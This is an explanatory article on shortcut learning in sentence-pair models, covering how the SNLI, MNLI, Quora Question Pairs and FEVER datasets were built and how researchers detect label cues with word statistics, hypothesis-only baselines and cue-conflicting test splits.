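# Shortcut learning in sentence-pair models: finding it, testing for it and reducing it

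## Sentence-pair tasks, their datasets and what counts as a shortcut

A sentence-pair model takes two sentences and outputs a label for the relation between them, such as whether the first implies the second or whether both ask the same question. Question-and-answer sites want these models for merging duplicate questions, and fact-checkers want them for comparing claims with sources. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used sentence-pair tasks to test language understanding, reasoning that a machine could hardly label the relation without working out what each sentence means.

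Models learn sentence-pair tasks from datasets of labelled pairs, and these datasets contain cues. A cue is a surface feature of a pair, such as a negation word or many shared words, that predicts the label without establishing the relation the label names. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue. It works on data like the training set but fails on pairs where the cue doesn't predict the label. Interest in the problem grew quickly after 2018, when researchers found that classifiers given only the second sentence of each pair could predict the label far more often than chance.

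### Three tasks and how people built their datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. One pair in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". Anyone who accepts the first will accept the second, so the label is entailment. (The standard is an ordinary reader's, not a logician's. Common knowledge about the world counts.)

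Earlier NLI collections were too small to train neural networks well. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) addressed this by paying people to write sentences. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw captions of photographs without the photographs. Using each caption as a premise, a worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The sample premise in the instructions was "Two dogs are running through a field", which a worker could answer with "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction.

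For each premise, a worker wrote three hypotheses, each to fit a label given in advance. The hypotheses therefore reflect any habits workers had for making a sentence false or merely possible.

The photographs also served to tie both sentences to a single scene, which largely settles whether they describe the same event. Without a shared scene, an annotator can't know whether "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" describe one event, and so contradict each other, or describe two, and so are neutral.

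SNLI contains 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels, with 10,000 each set aside for development and testing. For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to choose a label. The gold label, which is the answer used for scoring, was the one picked by at least three of the five people, and about 2% of the checked pairs had no gold label. This check is good at catching wrong labels, but it doesn't remove cues, because a hypothesis can contain a give-away word and still be labelled correctly.

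Captions describe concrete scenes in short, simple sentences, and they rarely involve time, belief or obligation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs. A typical neutral pair is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The training data covers five of the genres. The test data covers all ten, with a "matched" half from the training genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five. The premises are longer and more varied than SNLI's, but annotators still wrote one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect for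 each premise.

The second task is duplicate-question detection. Quora, a question-and-answer website, wants a single page for each distinct question, and in 2017 it released Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of over 400,000 question pairs, to encourage work on the problem. In Quora's example, "What is the most populous state in the USA?" duplicates a question about which American state has the most inhabitants, because anyone asking either one wants the same answer. Each pair has one of two labels, duplicate or not duplicate.

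Quora built its question-pair dataset by pairing questions that users had already asked. Its first sampling method produced far too many duplicates, so it added negative examples, some of them pairs of "related questions" on the same topic with different meanings. About 37% of the 404,290 labelled pairs in the resulting dataset are duplicates, according to *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019). But many negative pairs now came from a different source than the positive ones, so any trace of the source predicts the label. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) suspect this problem in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. For instance, a question that entered only as a "related question" may occur just once or twice in the dataset. Quora also warned that the sample does not represent the questions people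 ask on its site.

The third task, fact verification, is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or leaves the matter open. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the standard dataset, *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), from Wikipedia in two stages. First, annotators wrote short claims based on a sentence from an article. They also altered those claims in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, substituting something similar or something dissimilar, and making the claim more general or more specific. Then annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels selected the sentences that justified their choice. Unlike in SNLI, the people who wrote the claims did not assign the final labels.

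Even so, most annotators in trials struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to highlight and discourage such edits.

The original FEVER task requires a system to find its own evidence in Wikipedia. Research on cues usually supplies the evidence instead, which turns the task into a sentence-pair problem with the claim as the hypothesis and the evidence as the premise. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the claim is "Tim Roth is an English actor", the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that calls him "an English actor and director", and the label is "supports". "Not enough info" claims come with no evidence, so a sentence has to be found for each one. Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, taking a sentence from the closest-matching page or drawing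 one at random from Wikipedia. A random sentence will usually share few words with the claim, and a model can learn to use that as a cue too.

### The models

Three kinds of model are common in this research, and they differ mainly in how much information about word order they can capture. All three represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts so that words with similar uses get similar lists.

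The simplest is the decomposable attention model of Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Its starting idea is that inference can often get by on matching words. Suppose the premise is that Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning. To see that "Bob is awake" follows, it is enough to match "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". The model does this in three steps. It first scores every premise word $a_i$ against every hypothesis word $b_j$,

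$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j),$$

where $F$ is a small neural network, and uses the scores to compute, for each premise word, a weighted average of the hypothesis words that match it best:

$$\beta_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\, b_j.$$

It then uses a second network to compare each word with its match, in both directions. Finally, it adds up the comparisons in each direction and passes the two sums to a classifier.

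Because the last step is a sum, the order of the words makes no difference in the basic version, which is why people call it a bag-of-words model. The consequences are easy to work out on a pair of examples from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises contain exactly the same words, so the model must give both pairs the same label, and one of the two answers will be wrong whatever the training data looked like. (Parikh and colleagues also describe a variant with a little information about the distance between words.)

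Recurrent models read a sentence word by word and carry a memory forward. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) introduced ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, which is the recurrent model that appears most often in this literature. ESIM runs a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) over each sentence in both directions, so its representation of "judge" depends on the words before and after it. It then matches the words of the two sentences, much as the bag-of-words model does, and a second LSTM reads the results before the classifier chooses a label. ESIM can therefore tell the judge from the actor in principle, but training may not teach it to. SPINN, a less common relative, combines words into phrases by following a grammatical parse of the sentence.

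Pretrained transformers changed the training procedure as well as the architecture. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a large network on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The network was trained to fill in words hidden at random and to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. This pretraining gives the network a good deal of general information about language, but not the meaning of the label "entailment".

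That comes from fine-tuning, in which the pretrained network continues training on the labelled pairs of a particular dataset. BERT takes both sentences as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between them. Self-attention lets each word draw on every other word in either sentence at every layer. The network's final vector for the front marker, $C$, goes into one new layer with weights $W$, and $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$ gives a probability for each label. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, old and new (110 million in the smaller version of BERT), to raise the probability of the gold label, but the training objective does not specify how the network should arrive at that label.

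Researchers still use SNLI and MNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) fine-tunes a small pretrained transformer on SNLI to study the dataset's cues, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses SNLI and MNLI to evaluate large language models.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

A shortcut is usually defined as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or less familiar conditions. The definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected such failures from across machine learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, and *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, both still refer to that framework.

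Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels or location would each be enough to sort these pictures and any new ones made in the same way. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer.

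Carried over to NLI, the definition separates three sorts of rule:

- A rule may work only on the training set. A model could memorise all 550,152 SNLI training pairs and look up the answers, and it would have nothing to go on when a new pair arrived. This is overfitting, and an ordinary test set exposes it.
- A rule may also work on new pairs that come from the same source as the training pairs. Accuracy on such pairs is in-distribution accuracy, and it is what most benchmarks report. Shortcuts pass this test.
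- The intended rule compares what the two sentences mean. It should hold up on out-of-distribution pairs too, meaning pairs drawn differently from the training data.

What counts as "intended" is a human judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues admit, and for a task like NLI nobody can write the intended rule down. (If someone could, there would be no need to learn it from examples.)

An out-of-distribution test can reveal a shortcut only if it changes the relation between the cue and the label, and changing the topic is not enough to do that. MNLI's mismatched half is out of distribution in one sense, because it comes from genres the model has never trained on. But workers wrote its hypotheses to the same three-part brief. If they tended to use "not" when writing contradictions about travel guides, they probably did so for face-to-face conversations too, and the shortcut will still work for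 a model that relies on "not".

An SNLI example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The first three hypotheses below come from the dataset, and the fourth was invented for comparison.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Label under the rule "*not* means contradiction" |
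|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment | (rule does not apply) |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral | (rule does not apply) |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction | contradiction |
| The two men are not alone. | entailment | contradiction |

A model might label the third row "contradiction" because selling involves taking money and the hypothesis denies it. Another might give the same label because of the word "not", ignoring the premise. The test scores both as correct. This pair is cue-consistent, meaning that following the cue gives the right label. The two models give different labels only on the fourth row, which is cue-conflicting because following the cue gives the wrong label.

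Relying on a shortcut usually has little effect on a model's score on an ordinary test set, even though such sets contain some cue-conflicting pairs. In a hypothetical but plausible test set of 10,000 pairs, 500 have "not" in the hypothesis, and 400 of those are contradictions. Suppose two models give identical answers on the other 9,500 pairs. On the 500 pairs with "not", one model compares meanings and labels them all correctly, while the other calls them all contradictions. The second model makes 100 more mistakes, which lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. A score of 89% instead of 90% would not reveal that the model ignored the premise whenever the hypothesis contained "not". If every pair with "not" were a contradiction, the two scores would be identical.

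The bamboo-sticks pair is a valid example on its own. Gururangan and colleagues point out that such regularities do not make any single example incorrect. The problem is that, across the dataset, too many of the sentences containing a given word have the same label. A model takes a shortcut when it predicts the label from that word regardless of the premise. A good model should still take "not" into account, because it affects what the sentence means.

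Some cues depend on both sentences. In the judge-and-actor pairs, all the content words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, and a model might answer "entailment" whenever the overlap is that high. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" is cue-consistent and "The actor was paid by the judge" is cue-conflicting. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set around cases like these. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis could not find this cue.

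## Finding cues in the dataset

Researchers can look for cues in a dataset before training a sentence-pair model on it. They usually start with the easiest check, which is counting how often each word appears with each label. They then compare sentence lengths and word overlap between the paired sentences across labels. Finally, they train a classifier on only one sentence from each pair and measure how often it still predicts the correct label.

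### Counting words

Take a toy dataset of 300 hypotheses, 100 for each NLI label. A certain word occurs in 12 of them, and 10 of those 12 are contradictions. The simplest statistic is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{word}, \text{label})}{\text{count}(\text{word})}$$

Here that is 10/12, or 0.83. A word with no connection to the label would score about 0.33.

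Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})} = \log \frac{p(\text{label} \mid \text{word})}{p(\text{label})}$$

For the toy word the fraction is (10/12)/(1/3) = 2.5, so the PMI is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the word and the label were independent, the PMI would be zero. For any one label, PMI ranks words exactly as $p(\text{label} \mid \text{word})$ does, because the denominator is the same for every word. Both measures therefore have the weakness that a word that occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score for that label.

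Before computing PMI for the words in the SNLI and MNLI training sets, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts so that rare words would not dominate the top of the list. This is a drastic adjustment. Adding 100 to each of the toy word's three label counts lowers its share of contradictions from 83% to 35%. Among the words that still stood out in SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which look like replacements for a dog, a guitar and a beach in the premise. Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise doesn't settle, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or a reason for what someone is doing. Contradictions contain the negations "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping" and "cat".

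The cues "sleep" and "cat" make sense because SNLI's premises are photo captions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists ten give-away words for contradiction in SNLI, three of which are forms of "sleep". Most captions describe somebody doing something, so a worker in a hurry can contradict nearly all of them by writing that the person is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the "cat" cue to the many photos of dogs. No single word covers much of the data, though. "Because" is one of the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis in MNLI, but it occurs in only about 4% of neutral hypotheses.

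Some of these habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw an example with "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment, and purpose clauses are associated with neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, but nobody gave a second group of workers a different example, and people might well change "dog" to "animal" without any prompting.

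Phrases can be even more skewed toward one label than single words. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) collected patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses. In SNLI, 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral, and 96.4% of those containing "in this picture" are entailed.

### Testing whether a skew is more than luck

The toy word's 10 out of 12 could be a fluke. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a standard significance test in place of the arbitrary frequency cut-offs that earlier studies had used. If a word occurs $n$ times, $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of those occurrences with the label, and $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word carried no information, then

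$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

With three balanced labels $p_0$ is 1/3, and the toy word gets

$$z = \frac{0.833 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 12}} \approx 3.7.$$

Its share of contradictions is 3.7 standard errors above the base rate. Under a normal approximation, the probability of a share at least this high is about 1 in 8,000. But that approximation is only good when $n$ is large, and here $n$ is 12. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 1,800.

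That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are so many words to test. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, and if each occurred 12 times, about 15 would look this skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 12 times can't reach that threshold even if all 12 hypotheses are contradictions.

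A very common word, however, can pass the threshold with a tiny skew. The table below applies both formulas to counts of two-word phrases in SNLI's training hypotheses. The counts come from Román Jaimes's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences | Share that are contradictions | PMI | $z$ (approximate) |
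|---|---|---|---|---|
| any word seen once, in a contradiction | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| the toy word | 12 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 3.7 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 60 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 33 |
| man is | 56,721 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 13 |

PMI ranks the single occurrence level with "nobody is" and puts "man is" last. The $z$ score for "man is" is far beyond chance, while the score for the single occurrence is not significant. When Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, "for" and "to" scored highest for the neutral label and "there" scored highest for entailment. A list ranked by PMI would include few words like these.

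Whether "man is" deserves anyone's attention is another matter. $z$ measures how sure one can be that a skew exists, and a skew of three percentage points is of little use to a model on any one pair. Local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by $p(\text{word}, \text{label})$, is a compromise between size and frequency. Román Jaimes found that it still favoured common phrases too much, with "in the" first on the list for contradiction. Using the logarithm of the frequency instead put "nobody is" first. (The significance test also treats occurrences as independent, which they aren't quite. Some SNLI workers reused one sentence for many prompts.)

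A cut-off chosen without a statistical test can flag words whose labels are uneven only by chance. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) counts a word as biased if it occurs at least three times in a question-matching dataset and at least 80% of those occurrences have the same label. By this definition, 27% of the words in LCQMC, a Chinese dataset, are biased. Some clearly are, such as a word for "handy" that has the same label in 33 of 35 pairs. But if two labels are equally common, a word that occurs three times has a one-in-four chance of getting the same label every time, so a good part of the 27% may be noise.

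### Should any single word predict the label?

Setting $p_0$ to 1/3 implies that, in a good dataset, no word on its own would predict the label. Gardner and colleagues defend this claim for language understanding in general, and call a task that satisfies it a competency problem. Their main example is film reviews, where "amazing" occurs mostly in favourable reviews but can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader decides from how the words combine. On this view, a model can learn from "amazing" alone what reviewers tend to write, but nothing about how sentences get their meaning.

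They also offer a simple model of how skews arise. An annotator draws examples from a balanced pool with two labels, 0 and 1. Whenever a certain word turns up in an example with label 0, the annotator throws the example back with probability $r$. Among examples containing the word, everything with label 1 survives and only a share $1-r$ of those with label 0 does, so

$$p(1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

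With $r = 0.2$, that is 0.56. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data from the same annotator does not change the skew and only makes it easier to detect. SNLI fits this pattern, in that a random 24% of its training set contains far fewer significant words than the whole set.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree, so correlation alone can't identify the words that make a model fragile. Using a small artificial grammar, he showed that a word can correlate with a label even though changing the word would never change the label, and that a word can show no correlation even though changing it would. Both cases are easy to imagine in SNLI. "Cat" correlates with contradiction, yet replacing it with "rabbit" would rarely change the right answer. If "not" occurred equally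 often under all three labels, its $z$ would be zero, but deleting it from "The two men are not alone" would still turn an entailment into a contradiction.

Whether a cue is a problem depends largely on what the dataset is for. SNLI's photos mostly show people, so a sentence beginning "Nobody is" will usually be false of them, and even a fair sample of true and false sentences might show that skew. A program that only has to label captions could reasonably use it, and Gardner and colleagues accept the same for "amazing" when the aim is just to sort reviews accurately. But the skew gets in the way if the aim is to find out whether a model can compare two sentences. Gardner and colleagues' premise is also easier to accept for NLI than for reviews, because an NLI label describes a relation between two sentences and the hypothesis is only one of them. Either way, as Eisenstein points out, the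 test produces a list of candidates that someone who knows the task has to review.

### Length and overlap

Counts of individual words don't measure sentence length, which is also a cue in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed, compared with the third we would expect if length were unrelated to the label. Workers seem to have written neutral sentences by adding information to the caption and entailed ones by removing information from it.

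In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of pairs with other labels. Since the labels are balanced, the rule "if the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, answer entailment" would be right for about 96% of the pairs it applies to, but it would apply to only about 3% of all pairs.

### Training on one sentence

These counts consider one feature at a time, but a trained classifier can combine hundreds of weak ones. This is the reason to train a hypothesis-only model, an example of what Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) call a partial-input baseline in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They describe four steps: choosing which part of the input to keep, removing the rest from both the training and test sets, training a new model from scratch on what remains, and scoring it on the reduced test set. The model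 has to beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Given only the hypothesis, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI's matched half it reached 53.9%, against 35.4%. The mismatched half, with its unfamiliar genres, lowered the score only to 52.3%, which suggests that workers' habits carry over from one genre to another. (The pairs that fastText got wrong later became a "hard" test set for full models.)

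Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets with InferSent, a recurrent sentence encoder, and beat the majority baseline on six. The biggest gains relative to that baseline were on the two datasets where people had written hypotheses to fit a label: SNLI, with 69.0% against 34.3%, and MNLI, with 55.5% against 35.5% on the matched development set. In the other eight, people had only judged existing pairs, or a program had converted the pairs from another task. Gains on these were mostly small, and four datasets showed none. One of the four was MPE, which pairs each hypothesis with four captions of a photo. Even the MPE words most strongly associated with one label mostly have a $p(\text{label} \mid \text{word})$ between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 in SNLI.

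Some cues come from general knowledge rather than from the way a dataset was made. SPR is a converted dataset about the properties of people and things in a sentence, and the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). A typical hypothesis is that "Experts were sentient" in some event. A model can label it without the premise because experts generally are sentient, whereas campaigns, which also appear in the data, are not. Poliak and colleagues don't regard such knowledge as wrong, but an example that a model can answer from it doesn't test inference. On FN+, where a program swapped one word of each premise for a supposed paraphrase, the cue seems to be bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly labelled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had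 correctly labelled "not entailed".

Published hypothesis-only scores for SNLI range from 46% to 72%, partly because the classifiers had different features available. Liu and colleagues got 60.2% from single words associated with a label and 64.4% from patterns of several words. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) got the highest score, in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. They fine-tuned BERT on about a quarter of the training pairs and tested it on a filtered set of 6,525, so their score isn't strictly comparable with the rest. Mathew (2026) got the lowest, in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, using ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer with 14 million parameters.

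| Study | Classifier | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | single words | test set | 60.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | patterns of several words | test set | 64.4% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | test set | 67.0% |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent | test set | 69.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | BERT | SNLI, split not given | 70.1% |
| Proebsting and Poliak | BERT | filtered subset | 72% |
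| Román Jaimes | ELECTRA-small | validation set | 61.6% |
| Mathew | ELECTRA-small | test set | 57.7% or 45.8% |

Mathew gives 57.7% in the abstract and text but 45.8% in the table of results, and does not explain the difference. The same table lists 0.2 hours of training for the hypothesis-only model and 3.2 hours for the full one. Shorter inputs probably don't account for that whole gap, so the 45.8% may come from a run that was cut short. Román Jaimes trained the same network on the full training set for three epochs (passes through the data) and got 61.6%. That is still below the score of fastText, a far simpler model, which suggests that the training set-up is limiting ELECTRA's performance. These low scores don't mean that SNLI has fewer cues than people thought in 2018. A hypothesis-only score is a lower limit on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, so the higher scores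 in the table are the informative ones.

Poliak and colleagues recommended publishing a hypothesis-only score alongside every new NLI result, and the method has since spread beyond NLI. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) applies it to benchmarks for large language models, using a classifier whose only input is the single words and word pairs in each prompt. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, repeats the usual warning that such scores show that a cue exists, but that it takes a separate test to find out whether a full model uses it.

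### Claims in FEVER and questions in QQP

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence and got 61.7% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 33.3%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) without the evidence and 88.9% with it.

Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by LMI to find which were most associated with each label. "Did not" ranked first for "refutes", with 83% of its occurrences in refuted claims. FEVER's designers had tried to discourage annotators from simply adding "not", but some annotators seem to have used other negative phrases instead, since the list also includes "yet to" (90%), "refused to" (87%), "failed to" (88%) and "unable to" (88%). These phrases are also associated with "refutes" in the development set, so a model that learns them scores better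 in an ordinary evaluation.

BERT might also have learned some of the facts from Wikipedia during pretraining. To check this, Schuster and colleagues tested two versions of another model, InferSent, on claims alone. The version that started from pretrained word embeddings scored 57.3%, and the one that started from random embeddings scored 54.1%. Knowledge stored in the embeddings therefore accounted for about three points, and most of the remaining advantage over the baseline must come from the FEVER claims themselves.

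A classifier can do well on QQP without using the text of the questions. Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier only three numbers for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both. It got 79.6% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. With the third number alone, accuracy was 79.7%. An LSTM that used the text got 82.6%.

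A pair is usually a duplicate when both questions occur many times, but not when one is common and the other rare. That fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about the "related questions" that Quora added. A model that sees one pair at a time can't count occurrences, but it could learn what kind of question tends to recur. Frequency matters much less in NLI. In SNLI, hypotheses that workers used repeatedly are more often entailments, and using this pattern beat the majority baseline by about three points. In MNLI, the three numbers didn't help at all.

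QQP also contains more familiar cues, such as the difference in length and the percentage of shared words. Zhang and colleagues reached 68.2% using 15 simple text features that included these two. Models seem to learn such cues. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) notes that models trained on QQP do worse than random guessing on a test set of mostly non-duplicate question pairs made by scrambling words.

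### Hypotheses written by language models

Hypotheses written by language models can contain even stronger cues to the label than those written by hurried crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and Mistral 7B a third of SNLI's training premises and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They then trained hypothesis-only models on the results. BERT reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human ones.

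The cues in the language-model datasets were also much cruder than those in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each word, on the ten most informative words of each dataset. The classifiers were more than 60% accurate on all three language-model datasets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The word "swimming" occurs in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times.

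Bad labels don't explain the result for GPT-4, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of its labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than for SNLI. (They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.) The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label, so the models didn't copy SNLI. But their hypotheses contain some of the same cues. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's own.

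An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), points out that many of the give-away words also occur in the prompt. "There" signals entailment for GPT-4, "Someone" and "catch" signal neutral for Llama, and "The", "sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction for Mistral. This makes the priming explanation for SNLI's human workers look a little more likely, though here too nobody varied the example to see what would change.

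All three generators date from 2023, and the study used one prompt and did not filter the output, so its percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models or more careful pipelines. The check is easy enough to run on any generated dataset.

### Cues that a low score misses

A low hypothesis-only score is harder to interpret than a high one. Feng and colleagues made the point with an artificial dataset. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the combination reveals the label:

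| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model can use it to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can memorise the nine combinations of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence. Counting single words wouldn't reveal the cue, because every code word would have a PMI of zero with every label.

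Real datasets have milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only BERT one more word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the pairs that the model had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. One of these pairs has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". From the hypothesis alone, the model answered "entailment". Adding "camera" changed its answer to "contradiction", which is correct. The most similar training examples, by the model's representation, were captions of children with cameras, two of them smiling, paired with hypotheses about crying. The new answer is arguably a sensible guess, since people do smile for cameras, but the model reached it without comparing the two sentences.

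Word overlap is the best-known cue of this kind, and counting the words that both sentences share reveals it, but only if someone thinks to count them. Feng and colleagues argue that each baseline tests one guess about how a model might use a shortcut, and that nobody can list every possible shortcut. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT solved it easily when given the full input.

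## Testing a trained model on pairs where the cue misleads

To find out whether a full model relies on cues in its training data, researchers train it as usual and compare its accuracy on pairs where the cue points to the correct label with its accuracy on pairs where it points to a wrong one. A large gap suggests that the model relies on the cue.

### Splitting the existing test set

An ordinary test set already contains some cue-conflicting pairs, so the easiest test is to pick them out. Gururangan and colleagues did this for SNLI and MNLI with the fastText classifier they had trained on hypotheses alone. They put the test pairs it labelled correctly into an "easy" part and the rest into a "hard" part. They then trained three full models on the unchanged training data and scored them on each part. The most accurate was DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network), which detects patterns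 in a grid of word-by-word comparisons between the two sentences.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN gets about 7% of the easy SNLI pairs wrong and 27% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is much closer to the easy rate because two thirds of the test set is easy.

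Cues probably don't account for the whole gap. Some pairs are ambiguous or mislabeled, and these will tend to land in the hard part, where even a perfect reader would get some of them wrong. The models also clearly use the premise. FastText scores 0% on the hard part by construction, so a model that had learned only fastText's rules would score 0% too.

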